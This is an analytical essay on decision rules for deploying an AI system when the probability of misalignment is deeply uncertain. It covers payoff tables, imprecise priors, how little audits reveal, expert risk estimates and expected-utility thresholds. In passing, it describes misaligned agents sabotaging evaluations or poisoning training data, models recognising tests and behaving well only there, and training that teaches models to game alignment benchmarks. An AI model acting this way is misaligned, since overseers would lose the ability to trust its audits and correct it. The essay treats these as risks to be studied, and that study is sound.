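# Decision rules for deploying AI when no credible probability of misalignment exists

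## The deployment decision and what a decision rule needs

After training and testing an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system, a company decides whether to release it, and governments can have a say. The system may be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended in ways that could cause serious harm. A developer would hold back a system it knew to be misaligned, and would have one less major concern if it knew the system was aligned. The decision is difficult when audits cannot determine which is true and experts' probabilities of misalignment differ by orders of magnitude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

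Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome depends on facts the chooser does not know. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without a trustworthy probability. The rules give different answers, and when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, the choice of rule can determine whether a system is deployed.

### Deployment and misalignment

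California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines deploying a model as letting an outside party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other programs (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. Large developers must publish how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company, but the law prescribes no rule for getting from the review to the decision.

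"Deployment" here covers heavy internal use as well as release to the public, because serious damage could begin before any customer uses the system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which a company puts misaligned AI agents in charge of its AI research. The agents could poison the next model's training data or sabotage its evaluations, and the company, unaware, would then deploy that model too, internally or externally.

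Misalignment comes in degrees. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people routinely delegate to agents whose values differ from their own. For example, a client hires a financial adviser despite disliking the fees, because the adviser's competence makes up for them. The paper proves that letting an AI make any decision that might arise makes sense only if its values are very close to one's own, but that delegating one particular kind of decision can be reasonable even when the values differ considerably. The misalignment that makes deployment a hard choice is far more serious than an adviser's fees. Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and the causes it lists include a model evading its developer's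 control. Some of the outcomes people fear from AI are far worse than that threshold.

### Options, states and payoffs

The usual way to lay out a choice of this kind is a table. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The rows are the options, which are living on the boat and staying at home. The columns are the states, the possible facts that matter to the choice but that the person cannot control. Here, the boat is either seaworthy or unseaworthy. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state, with a number, called its payoff or utility, that measures how good the outcome is. Thoma assigns 200 to a year on a seaworthy boat, 20 to a year on an unseaworthy one, and 100 to a year at home in either state. If the person has probabilities for the states, these complete the description of the choice.

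The deployment decision has the same structure. Suppose a developer has finished training a capable model and has three options. It can deploy the model to everyone with its full abilities, release it only to vetted users with fewer tools and closer monitoring, or withhold it. Training has already shaped the system's goals, so the developer chooses the option (the row) but cannot influence those goals (the column).

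| Option | System is aligned | System is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | −1000 |
| Limited deployment | 30 | −80 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The six numbers, including the harm of 1000 from a misaligned system, are illustrative rather than measured, and every later verdict on this example depends on them. They represent gains and losses to society as a whole, compared with withholding. A company that kept most of the gains and bore only part of the losses would fill in the table differently. Decision theory applies to either version because, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains, it takes the decision-maker's objective as given and addresses only how to pursue it.

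Some of the entries depend heavily on judgement. The −80 for limited deployment is reasonable only if the restrictions mostly hold, even against a system that is trying to get around them. If they don't, the figure might be much closer to −1000, and limited deployment would lose most of its appeal. The zeros for withholding are right only if holding back does no harm of its own, which would be false if, say, a less careful competitor filled the gap. And −1000 is only ten times the size of the gain from a successful deployment, so someone who has human extinction in mind would want a far larger loss. A reader who rejects any of these assumptions can change the number and check which verdicts stay the same.

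Two columns are also a drastic simplification. *Friend or Foe* (2025) makes the same one, modelling delegation to an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned and leaving partial alignment for future work. Strictly, the states ought to cover everything relevant to the choice. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's test, on which a coarser table will do if the chooser has good reason to think that the full table would give the same answer. Whether the two-column table passes depends on the decision rule. Adding a third column for mild misalignment, with moderate losses from either kind of deployment, leaves the worst outcome in each row unchanged, so a rule that compares only worst outcomes would give the same answer, but one that weighs the columns by their probabilities could give a different one. No table of this sort helps with dangers that nobody has thought of,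 since the chooser has to list the states in advance.

### Dominance

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose someone proposes a version of limited deployment without the monitoring, which yields 30 if the system is aligned and −200 if it is misaligned. The original version dominates it, so the developer can reject the unmonitored version without any view about how likely misalignment is. Dominitz and Manski find near-consensus among researchers that decision makers should reject dominated options.

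Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives regulatory examples where similar reasoning is enough to reach a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should go ahead, even with no idea where in that range the benefits fall. But if the costs and the benefits of a new technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, the regulator can't use this reasoning to decide.

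The deployment table resembles the second case. Full deployment beats both alternatives if the system is aligned and loses to both if it is misaligned. Withholding does the reverse, and limited deployment comes second in each column. None of the three dominates another, so all three stay on the list. This is normal, because a safer option can never dominate a risky one that does better when things go well, and most options that people seriously debate have an advantage in at least one state. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, called situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting".

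### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The developer needs either a probability of misalignment or a way to decide without one. The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where one knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as an insurer knows how often houses burn down, and "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". A newly trained AI system looks like a case of uncertainty. Earlier models form a group of sorts, but they don't help much if the new model is more capable than any of them and nobody is sure which of them were misaligned.

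John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He did not count roulette as uncertain in the relevant sense, and he considered the weather only moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead were uncertain in this sense, and of such matters he wrote, "We simply do not know." People still have to act, and Keynes listed three habits that let them feel rational when they do. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust that current prices and opinions already sum up what lies ahead, and copy everyone else. Keynes thought all three habits were liable to collapse without warning. Sunstein gives an AI version of the first, the argument that past innovations did not produce horrific harm, so this one won't either.

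Knight's two categories are the ends of a continuum. Sunstein calls uncertainty bounded when the chooser knows that a probability falls within some range but knows nothing about where. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically the same as risk. A range of 1% to 99% is close to what Sunstein calls pure Knightian uncertainty, in which the chooser can name the outcomes but cannot put any probability on them. Sunstein thinks pure cases are rare in regulation, though AI may provide some of the exceptions. The broader term "deep uncertainty" covers everything from a wide range to the pure case. In all these cases, the chooser can list the outcomes but cannot justify a single probability for each.

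Some economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal it. Sunstein replies that this is true but irrelevant. His two Labrador retrievers also make choices about cars and strangers from which an observer could work out probabilities, and the dogs can still be badly informed. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could, if pressed, produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but no one would act on it. Sunstein's reply seems right, but it shows only that having a probability is different from having a good one. It leaves open what to do when a good one is not available.

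Knight supports this point less than the phrase "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. Knight wrote that when only a single case is at stake, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct, because people turn their own opinion into odds and act on those. Knight added that sensible people hardly ever treat a case as wholly isolated, except perhaps where their whole fortune or their life depends on it. A deployment that could end in catastrophe is very close to that exception. However, Knight was mostly describing how people behave, and the passage does not show that they are right to trust their own odds.

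### A set of priors

A prior is the probability that someone assigns to misalignment before considering the evidence at hand. A prior is credible if the evidence supports it well enough for informed people to accept it as a basis for decisions. Where no credible prior exists, one can instead use the set of all priors that the evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one precise probability and the committee as a whole represents the state of opinion.

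For the deployment example, let the set of probabilities run from 0.001 to 0.25. These ends illustrate a real disagreement among informed people. In Sunstein's terms the uncertainty is bounded, but the upper bound is 250 times the lower one. The set has no weights, so it does not make the middle of the range more likely than the ends. Anyone who averages the committee's numbers adds an assumption that isn't in the evidence.

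A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows that a set of probabilities can express something a single probability cannot. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing blue. The same people would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. A set of probabilities, in which the chance of blue ranges from zero to two thirds, can explain both choices as a preference for bets with known odds. Researchers disagree about how common this pattern is. Still, a developer might reasonably feel differently about a system with a known 5% chance of misalignment and one whose chance could be anything from 0.1% to 25%, and using a single prior of 5%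 for both would hide the difference.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that declining to name a number can be the product of clear thinking when the evidence would make any particular number "unwarranted and arbitrary". But a set of probabilities can also be badly chosen. Dominitz and Manski warn against two opposite mistakes in deciding which states to treat as possible, and both also apply to choosing priors. The first, incredible certitude, is confidence that the evidence does not support, as when a developer settles on 0.01 because the calculation requires a number. The second is a kind of nihilism that discards credible information, for instance by letting the set run from 0 to 1 when the evidence rules out most of that range. Stronger assumptions narrow the set but make it less credible, and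 no formula determines how strong they should be.

### What is left for the rule to decide

Decision rules need different inputs. Checking for dominance requires knowing only which option does better within each column. Comparing worst outcomes requires ranking outcomes across the whole table, but not knowing the distances between them. Most other rules need those distances too, so it must be meaningful to say that −1000 is more than twelve times as bad as −80. Sunstein thinks regulators can often supply rough distances even when they can't supply probabilities. Expected utility also requires a single prior, while other rules use a set of priors or none.

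Even when the payoff table and the set of priors are fixed, the verdict depends on the decision rule. Each of the three options is recommended by at least one rule with serious defenders, so two developers who agreed on every number above could still decide differently, one releasing the system to everybody and the other withholding it. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, was already examining criteria for such choices by the axioms, or general principles, that each satisfies. Decision theorists have not settled on one criterion since, and Dominitz and Manski describe the leading ones as reasonable ways to proceed, none of them uniquely best. Choosing the rule is therefore a large part of the deployment decision, and whoever chooses it has to defend the choice with arguments from outside the payoff table.

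## Why audits may not settle the question, and how far estimates differ

A developer whose priors range from 0.001 to 0.25 will want to narrow that range by testing the system. How much a test helps depends on how much performance on it differs between aligned and misaligned systems. The developer can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

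### What passing an audit is worth

Suppose 95% of aligned systems and 90% of misaligned ones pass an audit, and the developer starts with a 10% probability that its system is misaligned. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass, along with 855 of the 900 aligned ones. A pass would therefore lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to only about 9.5% (90 of 945). If just 5% of misaligned systems passed, the probability would fall to about 0.6% (5 of 860).

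The odds of misalignment are the probability of misalignment divided by the probability of alignment. In general, the odds after a model passes an audit equal the odds before it, multiplied by the rate at which misaligned models pass and divided by the rate at which aligned models pass. If the two rates are equal, passing leaves the odds unchanged, however long and expensive the audit was. The table applies this rule to three priors, with the pass rate for aligned models fixed at 95%.

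| Prior | After a pass, if 5% of misaligned systems pass | If 90% pass | If 95% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.095% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 1.7% | 24% | 25% |

The developer usually doesn't know which column applies. Suppose a misaligned system's chance of passing could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. After a pass, the lowest probability of misalignment in the set comes from combining the lowest prior with the best test, and the highest comes from combining the highest prior with a useless test. The set ran from 0.001 to 0.25 before the audit, and runs from roughly 0.00005 to 0.25 after it. A pass further reassures people who were already relaxed and trust the audit, but people who were worried and think misaligned systems would pass anyway have no reason to change their estimates.

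A fail also widens the set, leaving the bottom at 0.001 and raising the top to about 0.86. The set widens whatever the result because the audit introduces a second unknown, the rate at which misaligned systems pass it. Theorists of imprecise probability call this dilation. The audit still has some value, since a fail would alarm most people, but a pass gives the worried party no reassurance.

Running more audits helps only modestly. If a system passed ten audits that each let through 90% of misaligned systems, a 10% prior would fall to about 6%, assuming the results are independent. They probably aren't, because a system that recognized the first audit as a test would probably recognize the other nine. To bring the highest probability in the set below 1% with a single audit, the developer would have to show that fewer than about 3% of misaligned systems pass it, which requires testing the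 audit on systems known to be misaligned. Developers can train some on purpose, but these may be easier to catch than a system that became misaligned by accident.

### The evidence on current audits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's own Claude models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four considerations: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment, which is the audit itself. From each of these it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four are fairly independent, but they may not be. For instance, the good record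 of earlier models rests partly on earlier audits, which could have had the same blind spots.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

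Doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk is doubt about the misaligned pass rate. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because the model's limited capabilities reduce the damage it could do if misaligned. That is a reason to change the −1000 in the payoff table, but it has little bearing on the pass rate or the prior, so it leaves open how likely misalignment is. This reason also weakens as models become more capable.

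Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement after a full investigation would be.

METR (2026) had already raised a related problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it would catch a misaligned model. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may reduce that sensitivity. A misaligned model that can tell tests from real use has a reason to behave well in tests, which brings the pass rate of misaligned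 models closer to that of aligned ones. Recognition therefore makes a pass less informative, but it is not evidence of misalignment on its own, because an aligned model may also recognise the test and behave as it would have anyway.

In the safety report that described the evidence dilemma, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real-world use. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) has a section on the same problem. OpenAI supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with adversarial audits. Monitoring real use is sensible because a model that behaves well only in tests will eventually misbehave elsewhere, but monitoring may give no clear sign of a problem until harm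 has occurred.

Training can also make a test less informative. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game those benchmarks. If it did, misaligned models have become more likely to pass, and the models' goals may be no better than before.

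None of these sources gives a figure for how often misaligned systems pass, so the range of 5% to 95% is an assumption. Someone who knows a particular audit well might defend a narrower one. The upper end matters most to the worried party. If the developer could show that no more than half of misaligned systems pass, a 25% prior probability of misalignment would fall to about 15% after a pass.

### What the published estimates are estimates of

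If audits can't change the highest probability in the set, a lot depends on the initial set. The best-known published estimates concern different events, all much larger than the misalignment of one model. Extinction means everyone dies. Existential catastrophe usually includes extinction and outcomes in which humanity survives but never recovers. A catastrophe under California's Senate Bill 53 can be far smaller than either.

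In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, made estimates and tried to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the results for extinction. In a study published in March 2024, the institute compared a group concerned about AI with a group of sceptics. The figures for that study come from *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

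| Who gave the estimate | Event, with AI as the cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, late 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, late 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%; top quarter at 1% or more, bottom quarter close to zero |
| Concerned group, 2024 study | Existential catastrophe | 25% |
| Sceptical group, 2024 study | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% |

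Lohn describes the 2024 figures as estimates of existential catastrophe in one place and of extinction by 2100 in another, which shows how easily the two are confused. Some individuals have given higher estimates than either group. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 putting the existential threat at more than 50%. They and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. All the dated estimates are more than two years old, and the models of 2026 might have raised or lowered some of them.

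The deployment example also uses the sceptics' 0.001 and the concerned group's 0.25 as the ends of its set of priors, but it applies them to a different event. Nobody in these surveys estimated the probability that a particular model about to go on sale has the wrong goals.

Either of the two probabilities can be high while the other is low. If a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model with its abilities has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe once deployed, the chance of catastrophe from deploying it is only 0.2%. A person can also think the century very dangerous and today's model fairly safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. A developer deciding whether to deploy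 one model would be using the wrong number if they relied on a high estimate for the century, or if they took comfort from a low estimate for extinction when the model could still kill thousands.

More discussion may not bring the groups together. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. In the later study, the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. An audit of one model would do little to resolve these differences in how to reason about unprecedented events.

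### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is induction from similar past cases. They think the cases proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is deduction from a reliable model. This works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and its governance. The third, and the only one available for AI, is subjective judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

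Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a good track record can't make a subjective number trustworthy here. They imagine two forecasters. One always reports the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. To be 95% sure of the first forecaster scoring better, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a standard scoring method, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another common one.

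They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind does best to report its higher end.

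Forecasters have responded to some of these objections. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecasting", argues that events that look unique can still belong to useful classes. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For events too distant to score, researchers have tried rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In some tests, including predictions about Covid-19 policies, this worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the result but point out that the method solves only the problem of long delays. If forecasters share a bias, rewarding them for predicting one another will preserve it.

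Their argument about scoring overlooks that track records can't expose underestimates of this risk either. A forecaster who puts a risk at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand will look accurate until the event happens, and if the event is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast. The argument from selection gives some reason to expect overestimates, but it doesn't show how large they are, and it could not justify treating the probability as negligible.

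The essay's most persuasive argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and "the forecasters said 3%" is a poor one if the forecasters can't explain the 3%. This argument applies much more to regulators than to developers, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. However, a company that releases a dangerous model also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, so the line between private and public decisions is less clear here than for most products. A regulator who accepts the whole argument must still allow or forbid the deployment, and therefore needs a decision rule that doesn't rely on the forecasts.

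### Combining experts who disagree

One response to disagreement is to combine the estimates into a single number. The plain average of 0.001 and 0.25 is about 0.126. Another method, logarithmic pooling, raises each expert's probability for each outcome to a power that reflects the expert's weight, multiplies the results for each outcome, and rescales the products to add up to one. With two equally weighted experts, this means taking the square root of the product of their odds, which gives a probability of about 0.018. The plain average is seven times as high, which is enough to change which option in the payoff table has the highest expected utility.

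Logarithmic pooling has a useful property called external Bayesianity. If all the experts see the same audit result, pooling their views and then updating gives the same probability as updating each view and then pooling. This is the usual definition, though Lohn explains the property as the order of combining experts making no difference. Plain averaging lacks the property. With the good audit, which only 5% of misaligned systems pass, averaging the two priors and then updating on a pass gives 0.75%, while updating each prior and then averaging gives 0.86%. But under logarithmic pooling, a single expert who gives misalignment zero probability forces the pooled figure to zero, whatever the others think, and this flaw matters when the stakes are high.

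Keeping the whole set of priors avoids having to choose a formula for combining them, but it makes the choice of experts more important, because the most extreme experts determine the ends of the range. If the highest estimate is 0.25, adding one expert who says 0.9 raises the top of the range to 0.9, while adding fifty who say 0.05 changes nothing. The set also doesn't show whether an expert who says 0.25 has a lot of evidence or very little.

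Lohn proposes recording that difference with a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. The theory instead gives two figures. Belief is the probability supported by the evidence for a star, which is 1/6 because you know of only one star among the six sides. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star, which is 4/6 because you know two sides are blank. The gap between the two figures comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

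For AI risk, Lohn suggests recording three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn recovers a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The concerned group's 0.25 could then stand for either [0.25, 0.75, 0], a confident judgement with a Plausibility of 0.25, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which represents hardly any evidence on either side and has a Plausibility of 0.997.

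The two groups might agree about the evidence for catastrophe. If the sceptics hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group holds [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their Belief is identical, but their probabilities still differ by a factor of 250. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility but thinks it unlikely for these groups, given the reasons they offered. To find out, one would also have to ask the experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

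The same approach suits a weak audit. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard. The accusation supports an 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness tells us nothing either way. Similarly, a pass on an audit that is 30% reliable gives the triplet [0, 0.3, 0.7] for misalignment. Belief in misalignment is zero but its Plausibility is still 0.7, so a developer who reported only the Belief would badly mislead a regulator.

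Combining triplets brings back the problem of choosing a formula. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other, and the result depends on how the contradiction is handled. Dempster's rule spreads it proportionally over the other numbers, making Belief and Plausibility both 0.042. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, giving a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. So the same two estimates can produce a Plausibility from about 4% to 100%, depending on assumptions that the experts never stated.

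Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give strange results and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. The case for them is that they describe and communicate uncertainty better than a single figure does, and the two extra questions seem worth asking for that reason alone. But a triplet alone doesn't determine a decision. To use one with the payoff table, a developer could convert it into a single probability. Lohn's formula ignores the third number, which represents ignorance, and converts [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to 0.25. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 0.499. The developer could instead treat Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a set of priors, though Lohn warns that this reading can fail once someone has combined conflicting testimony.

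## Expected utility with a chosen probability

Once a developer settles on one probability of misalignment, by pooling the experts' estimates or trusting one expert, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the probability of the state in which it occurs.

### The threshold probability

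Let p be the probability that the system is misaligned, so the probability of alignment is 1 − p. In the deployment example, the expected utility of full deployment is 100 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p, or 100 − 1100p. The expected utility of limited deployment is 30 × (1 − p) − 80 × p, or 30 − 110p. The expected utility of withholding is zero for any p.

If the only choice is between full deployment and withholding, the developer should deploy when 100 − 1100p is above zero, or when p is below 1/11 (about 9.1%). In general, this threshold probability equals the gain if things go well divided by the sum of that gain and the loss if they go badly, here 100/(100 + 1000).

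If limited deployment is also an option, the developer should deploy fully when p is below 7.1%, choose limited deployment when p is between 7.1% and 27.3%, and withhold above that. Between 7.1% and 9.1%, full deployment is still better than withholding, but limited deployment is better than both.

The developer only needs to know where the probability falls relative to these thresholds. Two experts who estimate it at 0.5% and 5% would still agree on full deployment. But the priors in the example range from 0.001 to 0.25, and the best choice changes within that range. Full deployment is best at 0.001, while limited deployment is best at 0.25, where its expected utility is only 2.5. If the restrictions leaked slightly more and the loss under limited deployment were 100 instead of 80, withholding would be best at 0.25. The pooling formula also affects the decision, since the logarithmic pool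 of about 1.8% favours full deployment and the plain average of 12.6% favours limited deployment.

The thresholds fall quickly as the loss grows. In the table below, the gains are fixed and the loss under limited deployment is always 8% of the full loss, as in the original example.

| Loss from fully deploying a misaligned system | Full deployment beats withholding below | Full deployment is the best of the three below | Withholding is the best of the three above |
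|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 7.1% | 27.3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.76% | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.04% |

If the loss is set at a million, even the sceptics' 0.1% is high enough to justify withholding the AI. The experts' disagreement about probability then doesn't affect the decision, and the question becomes whether a million is the right figure for the loss.

### The argument that everyone already has a probability

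Some theorists think a developer cannot avoid using a single probability. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, proposed in 1926 that a person's degree of belief could be measured by the bets they would accept. Suppose a developer can choose between a prize if its system turns out to be misaligned and the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If the developer bets on the urn when it holds ten red balls but on the system when the urn holds five, the developer's probability of misalignment lies between 5% and 10%.

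In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage listed conditions that reasonable preferences should meet, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. One condition, completeness, requires the person to be able to compare any two options. Another is the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some state, that state should make no difference to which one the person prefers.

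Ellsberg's urn challenges the sure-thing principle. People who prefer betting on red to blue, but on "not red" to "not blue", violate the principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow also wins. Savage's defenders call this a mistake that people should correct on reflection. Ellsberg reported that several sophisticated people, including Savage, kept these preferences after reflecting.

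The theorem also leaves open which probability to use. A developer who uses 0.001 and one who uses 0.25 can both satisfy all its conditions. Milton Friedman's point that choices reveal probabilities has the same limit because, as Sunstein's reply shows, a revealed probability may have very little basis.

Using Savage's method to choose a probability would also be circular, because the method infers the probability from a person's preferences. If a developer already preferred limited deployment to both alternatives, an observer could infer a probability between 7.1% and 27.3%. A developer who doesn't yet know which option to prefer can't get a probability this way.

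The method is more useful for holding people to account. A company that accepts the payoff table and deploys fully is acting as if the probability of misalignment were below 7.1%. A regulator can ask the company to defend that figure, even if it insists it never made an estimate.

### Insufficient reason

A developer with no evidence for either state might assign both the same probability. This is the principle of insufficient reason, which Keynes renamed the principle of indifference. With two states, the probability of misalignment is 50%. Full deployment then has an expected utility of −450 and limited deployment has one of −25, so the developer should withhold.

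This answer depends on how the developer lists the possibilities. Suppose the harm of 1000 requires four things: the system has harmful goals, it can get past the monitoring, it acts on those goals, and nobody stops it in time. If the developer gives each step a probability of one half, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 1/16, or 6.25%, which favours full deployment.

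The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) include an illustrative calculation of this kind in *The Economics of p(doom)* and label it "radically agnostic". They give a probability of one half to each of four propositions: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over the main decisions in society, that its goals are misaligned when it does, and that an AI whose goals start out aligned later resists correction. Catastrophe follows if the first two are true and either the third or the fourth is also true, which gives a total probability of about 19%. This catastrophe is a much larger event than one bad deployment, but a developer who put 19% into the payoff table would choose limited deployment, so three ways of choosing a probability from the same ignorance have now led to three different options.

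The recommendation also depends on how the developer averages over the set of priors. If the developer treats every probability between 0.1% and 25% as equally likely, the average is 12.6%, which favours limited deployment. If the developer instead spreads the weight evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%, the average is about 4.5%, which favours full deployment. Neither method is obviously neutral, and the second is at least as natural as the first when experts disagree by orders of magnitude.

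The principle of insufficient reason works well for dice because the six sides are physically alike, and any sensible list of outcomes treats them the same. Alignment and misalignment have no such symmetry, so a developer who assigns each a probability of 50% is making a substantive claim about the system and should defend it.

### Bostrom and the risk of never launching

Expected utility also requires payoffs, and people disagree about those at least as much as about probabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economists Growiec and Prettner all apply expected utility to superintelligent or transformative AI, but Bostrom's conclusion is the opposite of theirs.

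In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have on average about 40 years left. With aligned superintelligence, Bostrom assumes medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately therefore gives more expected years of life than never launching if the probability of extinction is below 97.1%.

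This is the same threshold formula, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The gain is 34 times the loss, whereas in the deployment example the loss is ten times the gain. The difference arises because Bostrom treats the status quo as a condition that kills everyone anyway, and he compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33.3%.

The 97% figure shows that people who care only about the expected length of their own lives could accept a very large risk if the alternative is never having superintelligence and success brings radical life extension. It does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom then considers more complicated models and states that the analysis alone does not support any policy.

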